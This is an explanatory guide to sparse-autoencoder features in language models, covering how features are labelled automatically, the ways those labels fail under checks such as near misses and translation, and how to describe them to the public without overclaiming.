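# Explaining the internal features of AI models to non-specialists without overclaiming

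## What a feature is and how it gets its name

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between the text that goes in and the text that comes out. In much of the recent work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, researchers find recurring patterns in a model's internal numbers and give each one a short name in ordinary language. They call these patterns features. Some of the names are familiar ("Golden Gate Bridge") and some are alarming ("deception"). People outside the field usually know a feature only by its name, so anyone who explains such a finding to the public, or has to judge an explanation, needs to know what the researchers measured before they chose that name.

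### Activations and directions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation, that depends on the token and the text before it. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, an explainer for general readers, compares such lists to longitude and latitude. Just as two numbers fix a point on the earth, a few thousand fix a point in an imaginary space with a few thousand dimensions, where "cat" and "dog" lie close together. Movements through this space can also carry meaning. In Lee's example, subtracting France from Paris and adding Italy leads to Rome.

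Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that neurons, the small computing units inside the network, don't each stand for one thing. Its *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text, so no short name would fit it.

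The alternative is to look for directions. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across all the numbers in the activation, and an activation can lie far along it or not at all. The search is based on two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in the space of activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can use more of these directions than the space has dimensions, provided they are nearly at right angles to one another. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. That fits the superposition hypothesis, but the count alone is weak evidence because researchers set the number of available features before they start.

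A feature is a direction in activation space that some method has found, and its strength on a given text is a single number. This definition doesn't require the direction to correspond to a concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeats a caution from the review literature that there is no principled reason why the directions should make sense to a human.

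### Rewriting an activation as a sum

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few features chosen from a large set.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activation has only two numbers, (5.1, 3.8), and the autoencoder has three features.

| Feature | Direction | Strength on this text | Contribution |
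|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (3, 4) |
| C | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (5, 4) |

Features A and B are active and C is not. The sum misses the true activation by only (0.1, −0.2). The autoencoder's first layer computes each feature's strength by taking a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero. If the weights for C equal its direction and the constant is zero, C's weighted sum is −0.8 × 5.1 + 0.6 × 3.8 = −1.8, so its strength is 0.

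Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that made features widely known, write the same sum in general form:

$$\hat{x} = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_F d_F$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation, $b$ is a constant, each $d$ is a direction and each $f$ is its strength. Training reduces the sum of the squared error of the rebuilt activation (0.05 in the example) and the total of the strengths (7 in the example) multiplied by a penalty. The penalty keeps the list of active features short. A higher penalty makes the list shorter but the rebuilt activation less accurate.

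Templeton and colleagues applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

### From texts to a label

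The autoencoder delivers directions and strengths, and no words. Someone has to supply the label, the short description in ordinary language.

Templeton and colleagues worked out some labels by hand. For example, they noticed a feature that was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. To check whether the feature was specific to Python, they tried the same misspelling in C and Scheme, two other programming languages, and found it active there too. It was inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which suggested that it didn't respond to typing errors in general. It was also active on division by zero and invalid inputs, which involve no misspelling. They therefore labelled it a feature for errors in code, and added that many other features probably respond to different kinds of errors.

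Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so researchers have a language model write the labels. This automatic labelling goes back to OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the procedure to features and put its cost at about $200 for a million descriptions.

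1. The researchers run the model over a large body of text, 10 million tokens in this case, and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature they show a second language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. This model writes a short description of what the excerpts have in common.
3. A scoring model receives the description and a fresh batch of excerpts. From the description alone it predicts on which of them the feature is active.
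4. The researchers compare the predictions with the feature's real activity, and the match gives the label its score.

In one of their illustrations, the excerpts contain phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", and the resulting label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The third step was more demanding in OpenAI's original version. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reports that GPT-4 simulated the neuron's activity, that the score measured how well the simulation matched the real values, and that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly.

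A feature's label depends a good deal on which excerpts it is written from. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples are concise and specific but miss the weaker cases, while labels written from the whole range can become too broad to be informative. Practice still differs. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs its judging model to treat the point of strongest activity as the primary evidence and to be wary of labels such as "things" or "terms". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws excerpts from the top and from every quarter of the range, keeps the texts for writing labels separate from the texts for testing them, and has two models test each other's descriptions.

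A lay reader is unlikely to guess that, in all these variants, the label comes only from the texts that trigger the feature and not from what the feature does to the model's output. Ronge and colleagues stress that a feature's triggers and its effects are independent unless someone shows otherwise. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences, and the description of its triggering texts would be the same in both cases. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds mainly to sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it shifted the model's output towards war. Only the triggering texts and the effect on output together suggest that the feature is for expressions like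 "trade war" and "bidding war". Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, although its triggering texts have no simple description.

### Steering

To find out what a feature does to the output, researchers use steering, which means changing the activation along the feature's direction while the model runs and seeing what it writes. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) write the new activation as the old one plus $c$ times the direction, where $c$ sets how hard to push. In the invented example, adding 6 times direction C moves the activation from (5.1, 3.8) to (0.3, 7.4). The later layers then continue from a point at which C is strong, although nothing in the text called for it. Templeton and colleagues used a related method called clamping, which holds a feature's strength at a chosen value.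 When they clamped their feature for transit infrastructure to five times its highest natural strength, Claude's brief advice on getting to a nearby grocery store changed from walking to walking across the bridge. The same technique produced Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The result can depend on the size of the push. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", at one setting the model replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher.

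### Four translations

A public explanation of a feature passes through four translations, one of which is the measurement itself. The measurement turns an activation into a short list of feature strengths and loses whatever the features fail to reconstruct. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to about a third of it may be missing from any list of active features. The list also covers only one layer of the model, and it depends on which set of features is used. The set of 1 million contains a feature for popular tourist attractions that is active on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel, while the set of 34 million has one whose strongest activity is almost entirely on the bridge. The same sentence about San Francisco can therefore produce a general reading or a specific one, even though the model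 hasn't changed.

A feature's label leaves out how strongly the feature was active. The bridge feature picks out the Golden Gate Bridge when it is strongly active, but Templeton and colleagues found that it is also weakly active on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits strong activation but overstates weak activation, and someone who learns only that the feature "was active" cannot tell which occurred. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a label's wording also depends heavily on the prompt and on the model that writes it.

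A feature's label is only a phrase, and the verb added to turn it into a sentence can introduce an untested claim. Even researchers do this. Templeton and colleagues steered a feature for addition while Claude was working out the result of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the program returns the sum of its inputs. They describe the model as "tricked" into believing that it had to add, but the experiment recorded only a different answer and explanation, and belief is one interpretation of these. A sentence about a "deception" feature can go even further beyond the evidence, because the feature may be active when the model reads about a lie. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the mere existence of such features, and distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying.

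The last translation, from sentence to headline or picture, tends to remove words of quantity. Lee writes that people can understand "many" of the features, but in the headline Anthropic "decoded the vectors". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post named after the paper, Willison credits Anthropic with "millions of understandable features". The largest autoencoder did have roughly 12 million features that were not dead, but the paper's comparison of interpretability between features and neurons used 100 randomly chosen features. The title of a United Nations University post, *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, refers to a mind, which is much more than an autoencoder can measure. Pictures can also be selective. Templeton and colleagues illustrate a feature with coloured passages from the 20 texts on which it is most active, so the viewer sees the feature at its most convincing.

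How much these losses matter depends on who is reading and what they have to decide. General readers may be deciding how far to trust a chatbot, or whether to take it literally when someone says a machine "knows" or "lies". Journalists decide which sentence becomes the headline, and some people will read only that. Legislators may have to decide whether a developer's inspection of its own model should count as evidence of safety, alongside tests of what the model does. A business customer may be choosing a product because the seller claims to detect or reduce unwanted behaviour from inside the model. Lee already mentions such tools as a possible use of the research. Legislators and customers want to know how the model behaves, but an automatic label on its own describes only the texts that activate the feature.

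## Checking the name before using it

Ronge and colleagues point out that Anthropic's researchers, in their later work on steering, treat automatic labels only as hypotheses about the concepts behind the features. A writer can test a label before using it in a public explanation, and most of the tests need no mathematics. The website Neuronpedia lists features of several open models with their labels and the texts that activate them, and users can try their own sentences. Only the developer can run these tests on a closed model such as Claude, so a journalist or legislator has to ask for the results.

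Ronge and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's small open model. They used ready-made autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels. They say they lacked the resources to be exhaustive "or even properly representative", and that they chose their examples to caution against generalising from the successes other papers cite. Their cases therefore show ways a label can fail, but can't be used to estimate how often labels fail.

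### Read the weak texts as well as the strong ones

The simplest check is to read texts that activate the feature strongly, moderately and weakly. If the label is right, the texts become less relevant to it as the activation weakens, but they stay on the same subject.

A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" passes this check. In a passage about a café, it is active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso", and more strongly the closer a word is to coffee, though it misses some specialist terms such as "portafilter" and "crema". It is active on German and Japanese translations of the passage too. Ronge and colleagues also wrote sentences at four levels of relevance. Examples, from least to most relevant, were about quantum physics, people chatting in bistros, a macchiato, and a creamy cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse. The feature's average and highest strength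 both rose with each level. Some more abstract labels, such as one for expressions of regret, mourning and sadness, also matched their features well.

A label fails this check when the texts that activate the feature more weakly are about something else. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide by a lay writer, gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God". Such a feature might turn out to be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even on text with no logical connection to God.

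A label also fails when the feature is active on almost every token. In Llama, a feature in layer 15 is labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" and is active on 96.67% of tokens. Very few of those tokens can be about climate change, so a reader learns almost nothing from hearing that the feature "was active" on a text. Another feature, with a label about accountability and oversight in institutions, is active on 93.88% of tokens. The labels don't include these percentages, and someone who reads only the texts that activate a feature most strongly won't notice the problem. It makes sense to look up the percentage before reading any texts.

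Some features are strongest on a technical marker at the start of every text the model reads. Ronge and colleagues found this for a feature labelled "phrases related to weight loss and body shaping techniques". Anyone who reports a feature's strength as a share of its maximum should therefore check where that maximum occurred.

Features that are active on most texts also strongly influence any summary of which features were active. Zhang and Wang (2026) compared autoencoders in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found that the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation strength on a text, and more than 30% in some autoencoders. The features that contributed most were also harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. So a list of the "top features" for a text may well begin with the least reliable labels.

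### Try near misses

A near miss is a text that resembles the texts that activate the feature but lacks what the label describes. If the feature also activates on a near miss, the label is wrong or incomplete.

The easiest near misses to invent share letters or a word with the triggers. In layer 29, Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to coffee" that is active on the token "coff", so it responds to both "coffee" and "coffin". When they turned this feature down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" rather than "coffin", which also suggests that the feature is about the letters. A feature labelled as being about Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals".

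A feature can also respond to a word in senses that its label doesn't cover. The label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" fits a sentence about loud noise and a sentence about new ideas, but the feature is just as active on "exposure" when a photographer adjusts a camera. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the automatic label is at fault or the feature combines several human concepts. A better label would solve the problem if the label is at fault, but there may be no short, accurate label for a feature that combines several concepts.

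Another method is to keep the surrounding words and replace the concept. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. A feature for topics related to coffee is active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". This second feature fits its label, although someone who saw only "Africa" highlighted might think it was a feature for Africa.

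Near misses are especially important when the label names a mental process. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that responds to a fixed set of words, among them "sharing", "interface" and "students", that often occur in word problems and technical descriptions. The feature could easily be mislabelled a reasoning feature, because it is strongly active on passages of step-by-step reasoning, such as one that works out how a child shares toys with three siblings. But it is also strongly active on "The new computer features a robust interface" and "We label this step Text Acquisition", which contain no reasoning.

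Researchers can also look for near misses of the opposite kind, texts that fit the label but leave the feature inactive. Suppose the triggering texts are all about tennis and the label is "sport". If the comparison texts are recipes and tax forms, a model that uses this label to predict the feature's activity will do very well, and will go wrong only if it is given a text about another sport, such as football. For this reason, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select comparison sentences that closely resemble the triggers. They report that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and that these harder comparisons refute them more effectively. A label's high score therefore means little unless one knows which texts the researchers used for comparison.

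### Reword and translate

The triggering texts are only those on which the feature was active, so they can't show the cases it missed. This is a serious gap if someone proposes to use the feature as an alarm. A feature labelled "harmful requests" might be active only on harmful requests and still be inactive on half of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those known to activate it. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They didn't generate the new texts from the feature's label, because a bad result might then have been due to a bad label.

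They applied the test to an autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 1,347 features with very high scores for their labels, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were good enough, human judges compared some of the failures with real triggers without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable from the triggers, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real triggers.

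About 6% of these well-labelled features had poor sensitivity. This is fairly reassuring, but it applies to a favourable selection of features. Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled, because they had to leave out those that are rarely active or need a longer stretch of text.

Translation is a harder test than rewording. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one into the other without changing a word. Karne took features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and kept those whose labels describe content, such as "Olympic athletes". If such a label is right, the feature should be active on every version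 of the sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which it was not, for an early and a late layer.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features missed the Serbian sentences 30.1% of the time, averaged over the two alphabets, compared with 7.3% for the reworded English ones. They missed Serbian in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same words in Latin script. For instance, the "Olympic athletes" feature was active on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

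The fourfold gap is probably too large. Karne chose the features because they were active in English and Russian, which favors those two languages, and therefore treats the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem. All the figures still call for caution, because Karne read the features only at the last token of each sentence. A feature that was active only earlier in the sentence therefore counts as a miss. A miss may also mean that a more general feature was active instead.

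The same study gives good evidence that features can carry meaning across languages. For an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, the active features overlapped by 39% on average, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Many of the labels therefore identify the subject correctly and are wrong only about how widely they apply. Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. This fits the order of the results but hasn't been tested. If researchers have checked a "deception" feature only on English text, a public explanation shouldn't imply that the feature would also respond to deception in Serbian.

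### Compare features with similar labels

A label can pass all of these tests and still fail to single out one feature. In layer 18 of Llama, Ronge and colleagues found five features with labels about coffee. For each label, they chose ten terms that should fit it better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the feature about cafés. Then they measured how active each feature was on each list. The table below shows their rescaled results, with a column for each list and a row for each feature. If the labels separated the features, the bold number would be the highest in every column.

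| Feature | Drinks list | General coffee list | Experiences list | Cafés list | Culture list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | **0.48** | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.5 | 4.16 |
| Coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | **0.86** | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | **4.18** | 3.35 |
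| Coffee's cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | **1.09** |

The feature with the matching label scores highest in only two of the five columns. The café feature leads clearly in its column, and the general coffee feature leads narrowly in its own. On the terms for coffee's cultural significance, the general feature scores 4.16, while the feature with the matching label scores 1.09. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the descriptions don't distinguish between the features, though the café label does better than that conclusion suggests.

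More than 150 features across all 32 layers have "coffee" in the label. Three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have the same label, "references to coffee", but are active on different parts of the same text. The one in layer 29 is the one that is also active on "coffin".

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed 722 features from two small models, using handwritten labels published by another research team. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone belonged to 101 features in various layers of both models. The labellers' notes show that these features differ. One is active in algebra, another in scientific texts, and another mainly on nouns in a certain grammatical position. On average, knowing only a feature's label leaves the equivalent of about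 seven equally likely candidates.

The 82.1% figure applies only to this collection, whose most common labels are mostly about grammar, particularly singular and plural, and there are few short ways to write "plural nouns". McCann also gives 470 features for one model and 277 for the other, but these don't add up to 722, even after removing the one duplicate mentioned. McCann expects automatic labels to be worse but didn't measure them. The coffee features suggest that identical wording may be the wrong thing to count. Most of their automatic labels are longer than "plural nouns" and differ from one another, but the differences in wording don't reliably match differences in activity.

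The usual score for a label can't reveal this problem, because it measures only whether the label predicts the activity of one feature. "Plural nouns" could score highly as the label for each of 101 features. McCann proposes a different test, which a writer can imitate on a small scale. The writer picks two features that are often active on the same texts, collects texts on which only one of them is active, and asks a judge which texts fit the first feature's label. If the label suits both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. McCann has not yet run this test, and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much per feature as an ordinary score.

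Features may share a label for good reason, such as when a model represents the same thing in several layers. But a writer who has found five coffee features in one layer can't describe what "the" coffee feature does.

### Look for the feature in another autoencoder

As the Golden Gate Bridge feature showed, a larger autoencoder can contain more specific features than a smaller one. Ronge and colleagues retell another example from the same study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoder with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven, each more specific.

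This is called feature splitting. Training penalises the total of the feature strengths, and rebuilding an activation from one feature that fits it closely incurs a smaller penalty than rebuilding it from several general ones. An autoencoder with more features has room for more of these specialised ones. Ronge and colleagues compare a larger autoencoder to a stronger microscope, a helpful comparison as long as the finer features are distinct. Their five coffee features may be the result of a split, and four of the five respond to much the same terms.

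Splitting can also damage the general feature that remains. Tian and colleagues describe a related effect, feature absorption, in which a feature for mathematics stays inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. The label "mathematics" would then be wrong about the texts that seem to fit it best. They also found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. A larger autoencoder can therefore provide more specific labels, but its features respond less reliably to what those labels describe.

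There is no agreed way to choose how many features an autoencoder should have. Zhang and Wang explain that if it has fewer features than there are concepts, it must leave some concepts out or put several into one feature, and if it has more, some features will be duplicates or never become active. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so nobody can say which situation applies.

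The check is to take a second autoencoder for the same layer and look for a feature that is active on the same texts. If a close match exists, the label is less likely to depend on one researcher's settings. If the second autoencoder has only a broader feature or several narrower ones, the subject is probably real but its boundaries depend on the autoencoder. If nothing similar turns up, the feature may be an accident of training. McCann cites two studies in which nearly identical training produced different sets of features, so this last result is a real possibility.

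Two further results show why it is risky to skip this check when an autoencoder scores well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. The autoencoders used on Claude 3 Sonnet had a similar figure, at least 65%, although artificial data may be a poor guide to a real model. McCann also mentions a study in which automatic labels scored about as well on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, as on a trained one. A good score therefore shows only that a label fits a pattern in the texts, which the model may not have learned.

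### Features or neurons

Even a feature that turns up in every autoencoder is something a second network learned about the model, not a part of the model the way a neuron is. Researchers disagree about whether this matters.

The argument for using features rests on the superposition hypothesis, which implies that each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. Zhang and Wang conclude that we can't use an explanation in terms of neurons to determine which concept was involved when a neuron was active. On this view, we need some kind of decomposition, and the faults of today's autoencoders are a reason to build better ones.

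In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata started OpenAI's project for labelling neurons automatically and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability research company. The essay's main claim is that most neurons in modern models have one main job, so researchers can study them directly. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

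Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the end result might call the triggers unrelated. Cammarata sees one meaning that grew in small steps, and calls the process recursive generalization. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this standard is too loose and that several of the examples still mix meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

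The most striking comparison in the debate is between the OpenAI project's 2023 finding that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable and the new figure of 90%. The blogger thezvi objects in *I Can See Everything* that this comparison is unfair because the numbers come from different models and different tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model used in 2023, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. That is still a large increase, though the standard for "one main meaning" may have changed along with the tools.

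If Cammarata is right, people who write about neurons will no longer have to ask which autoencoder a name came from. The level of detail will still vary, though. When Cammarata retrained image models at different sizes, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one had neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, but it results from the model's size rather than a researcher's choice of autoencoder.

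The other checks would still be necessary. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how much of a neuron's weak activity one examines. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, because it may do something quite different in combination with others. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its supporting technical paper has not yet appeared. Until it does, a writer can report that researchers disagree about the right unit, and should make clear whether a given name belongs to a neuron or to a feature from a particular autoencoder.

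## Choosing between "concept" and more literal wording

Once a label passes these checks, the writer still has to decide what to call the thing it describes, such as a concept, a thought or a pattern, and which verb to use for the model. Everyday words keep the sentence short, but readers bring everyday assumptions to them. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Bender and Inie argue for more literal descriptions of AI in research, journalism and ordinary speech, and admit that this "might feel awkward at first".

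### What plainer wording costs

The table describes the Golden Gate Bridge feature in seven common ways, using invented sentences. The numbers are word counts.

| Framing | Everyday sentence | Plainer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Claude has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. (9) | Claude contains a pattern that is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. (14) |
| Thought | Claude was thinking about the bridge. (6) | The bridge feature was active while Claude processed the question. (10) |
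| Inner monologue | Claude's inner monologue turned to the bridge. (7) | The bridge feature became active before Claude wrote anything about the bridge. (12) |
| Mind reading | Researchers read Claude's mind. (4) | Researchers listed the features that were active at one layer of Claude. (12) |
| Brain scan | A scan showed Claude's bridge area lighting up. (8) | The bridge feature was strongly active on the last three words. (11) |
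| Microscope | Researchers looked at Claude through a microscope. (7) | Researchers trained a second network to rebuild Claude's activations from a few features at a time. (16) |
| Dial | Researchers turned up the bridge dial. (6) | Researchers raised the feature's strength, and Claude mentioned the bridge more often. (12) |

The plainer sentences take 87 words instead of 47. Six of the seven also contain the word "feature", so readers can understand them only if the writer has already explained that word.

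The word "thought" is accurate in that models go through intermediate steps. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes what researchers found when a model completed the phrase "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". Features for capitals and states became active, then one for Texas, and this made "Austin" a more likely next word. Grindrod calls this "something like a thought process". But readers may also infer from "thought" that the model was aware of Texas or had an opinion about it, and the active feature isn't evidence of either.

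"Inner monologue" rightly implies that something happens before the answer and may differ from it. But a monologue consists of sentences, while a list of active features doesn't show how those ideas relate. If features for bridges, danger and repairs are active, the text could be either a warning that a bridge is unsafe or a report that engineers have made it safe. Readers may also confuse the phrase with the reasoning that many chatbots write out before they answer.

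Scott Alexander begins his guide on Astral Codex Ten by defining the field as the science of "reading an AI's mind", and he puts the phrase in quotation marks. Researchers can learn things that the model's answer doesn't contain, but readers may wrongly infer from the phrase that researchers see everything and can catch any lie. Alexander reports that attempts to use features for practical jobs such as lie detection generally failed to outperform simpler methods. For a headline, "Researchers look inside Claude" is as short as "Researchers read Claude's mind" and implies less.

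A brain scan and a list of active features both record activity, but researchers still have to work out what that activity is for. Readers who hear "brain scan" may picture a region that lights up, but a feature is a direction and has no location of its own. The comparison is only three words shorter than the plainer sentence.

"Microscope" conveys that researchers need an instrument to see the detail, but readers may conclude that the features existed in exactly that form before anyone looked, as cells do. Feature splitting shows that the features depend partly on the size of the autoencoder. Literal wording is hardest to use here because it has to introduce a second network. A writer can keep the microscope by adding that researchers have to build a new one for each model, and that two of them may show different things.

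The dial metaphor comes from researchers. Ronge and colleagues quote an Anthropic team that "artificially dialed up and down various features" to check its interpretations. The metaphor fits because researchers can set a feature's strength as a number. But a radio's volume dial changes only the volume, and readers may expect adjusting a feature to be as selective. Grindrod notes that noticeable results require a strength the feature wouldn't usually reach, and that the model often starts to produce nonsense.

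### When a feature deserves the word "concept"

Literal wording can also leave out too much. "A pattern that is active on text about the bridge" could equally describe a simple detector for the word "bridge". According to the Claude 3 Sonnet study, as quoted by Ronge and colleagues, many features respond to the same concept across languages, and in images as well as text. Some also respond to both code with a security flaw and abstract discussion of such flaws. A keyword detector can't do this, so for these features "concept" gives the reader true information that the literal wording omits.

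The difficulty is that philosophers disagree about what a concept is. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids the dispute by asking what concepts do. They let people sort things, so that someone with the concept of a metro can tell that the systems in London and Munich both count. They also let people perform tasks. A child who has learned addition can solve problems she has never seen before, though perhaps only with positive numbers, since learning a concept is a matter of degree. From these two roles Freiesleben derives two conditions. A part of a model represents a concept if:

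1. the part is active when the model meets instances of the concept, and
2. removing or changing the part removes or changes the role of the concept in the model's predictions.

Freiesleben uses "represents" in the same sense as when we say that the letter *m* represents mass in Newton's law of gravitation. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and removing it leaves the network unable to solve common addition problems. A writer who uses the word this way makes no claim about a mind.

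Freiesleben's review of image classifiers, networks that name what a picture shows, illustrates why both conditions matter. One research team compared where single units were active in a picture with the areas that people had marked as showing a concept. The team counted any overlap above 4% as a match, and even the best examples it presented overlapped by no more than 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When a follow-up study removed units, performance on the affected class of pictures fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. Freiesleben concludes that networks may learn human concepts but probably don't represent them in single units.

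This conclusion leaves the question open for features, which are directions across many units. Freiesleben allows a "part" to be a combination of other parts, so a direction can qualify. Ronge and colleagues adopt the two conditions as a working definition for features. On this definition, a feature represents the concept of coffee if it is reliably active when coffee comes up in the input and if changing it changes what the model writes about coffee. An automatic label usually provides evidence only for the first condition. If labelled "competition", the feature that responds to business competition but pushes the model's output towards war would fail the second condition.

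A feature can also meet both conditions for something that has no everyday name. Freiesleben's example is a texture typical of sweaters, which helps an image classifier even though people don't rely on it. Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts of this kind than human ones. If so, some feature labels are only the closest available words.

Even where "concept" is justified, a general reader won't know Freiesleben's definition and will assume the everyday meaning. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni call this kind of ambiguity strategic polysemy, in a paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). Their examples include "hallucination" and "introspection", which have a narrow technical meaning for researchers and a broader human one for everyone else. A writer can reduce the ambiguity of "concept" by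 giving the evidence in the same sentence, for example that the feature responds to the bridge in English, in Japanese and in photographs.

### Whether a feature has a meaning of its own

People who have the concept of a bridge also know that bridges cross rivers and carry traffic, and that tunnels do a similar job. Freiesleben mentions the philosopher Boge's view that networks have only stand-ins for concepts, which play the right part in some contexts but lack these relations to other concepts. Grindrod's argument is also about relations, but it starts from how language models represent words.

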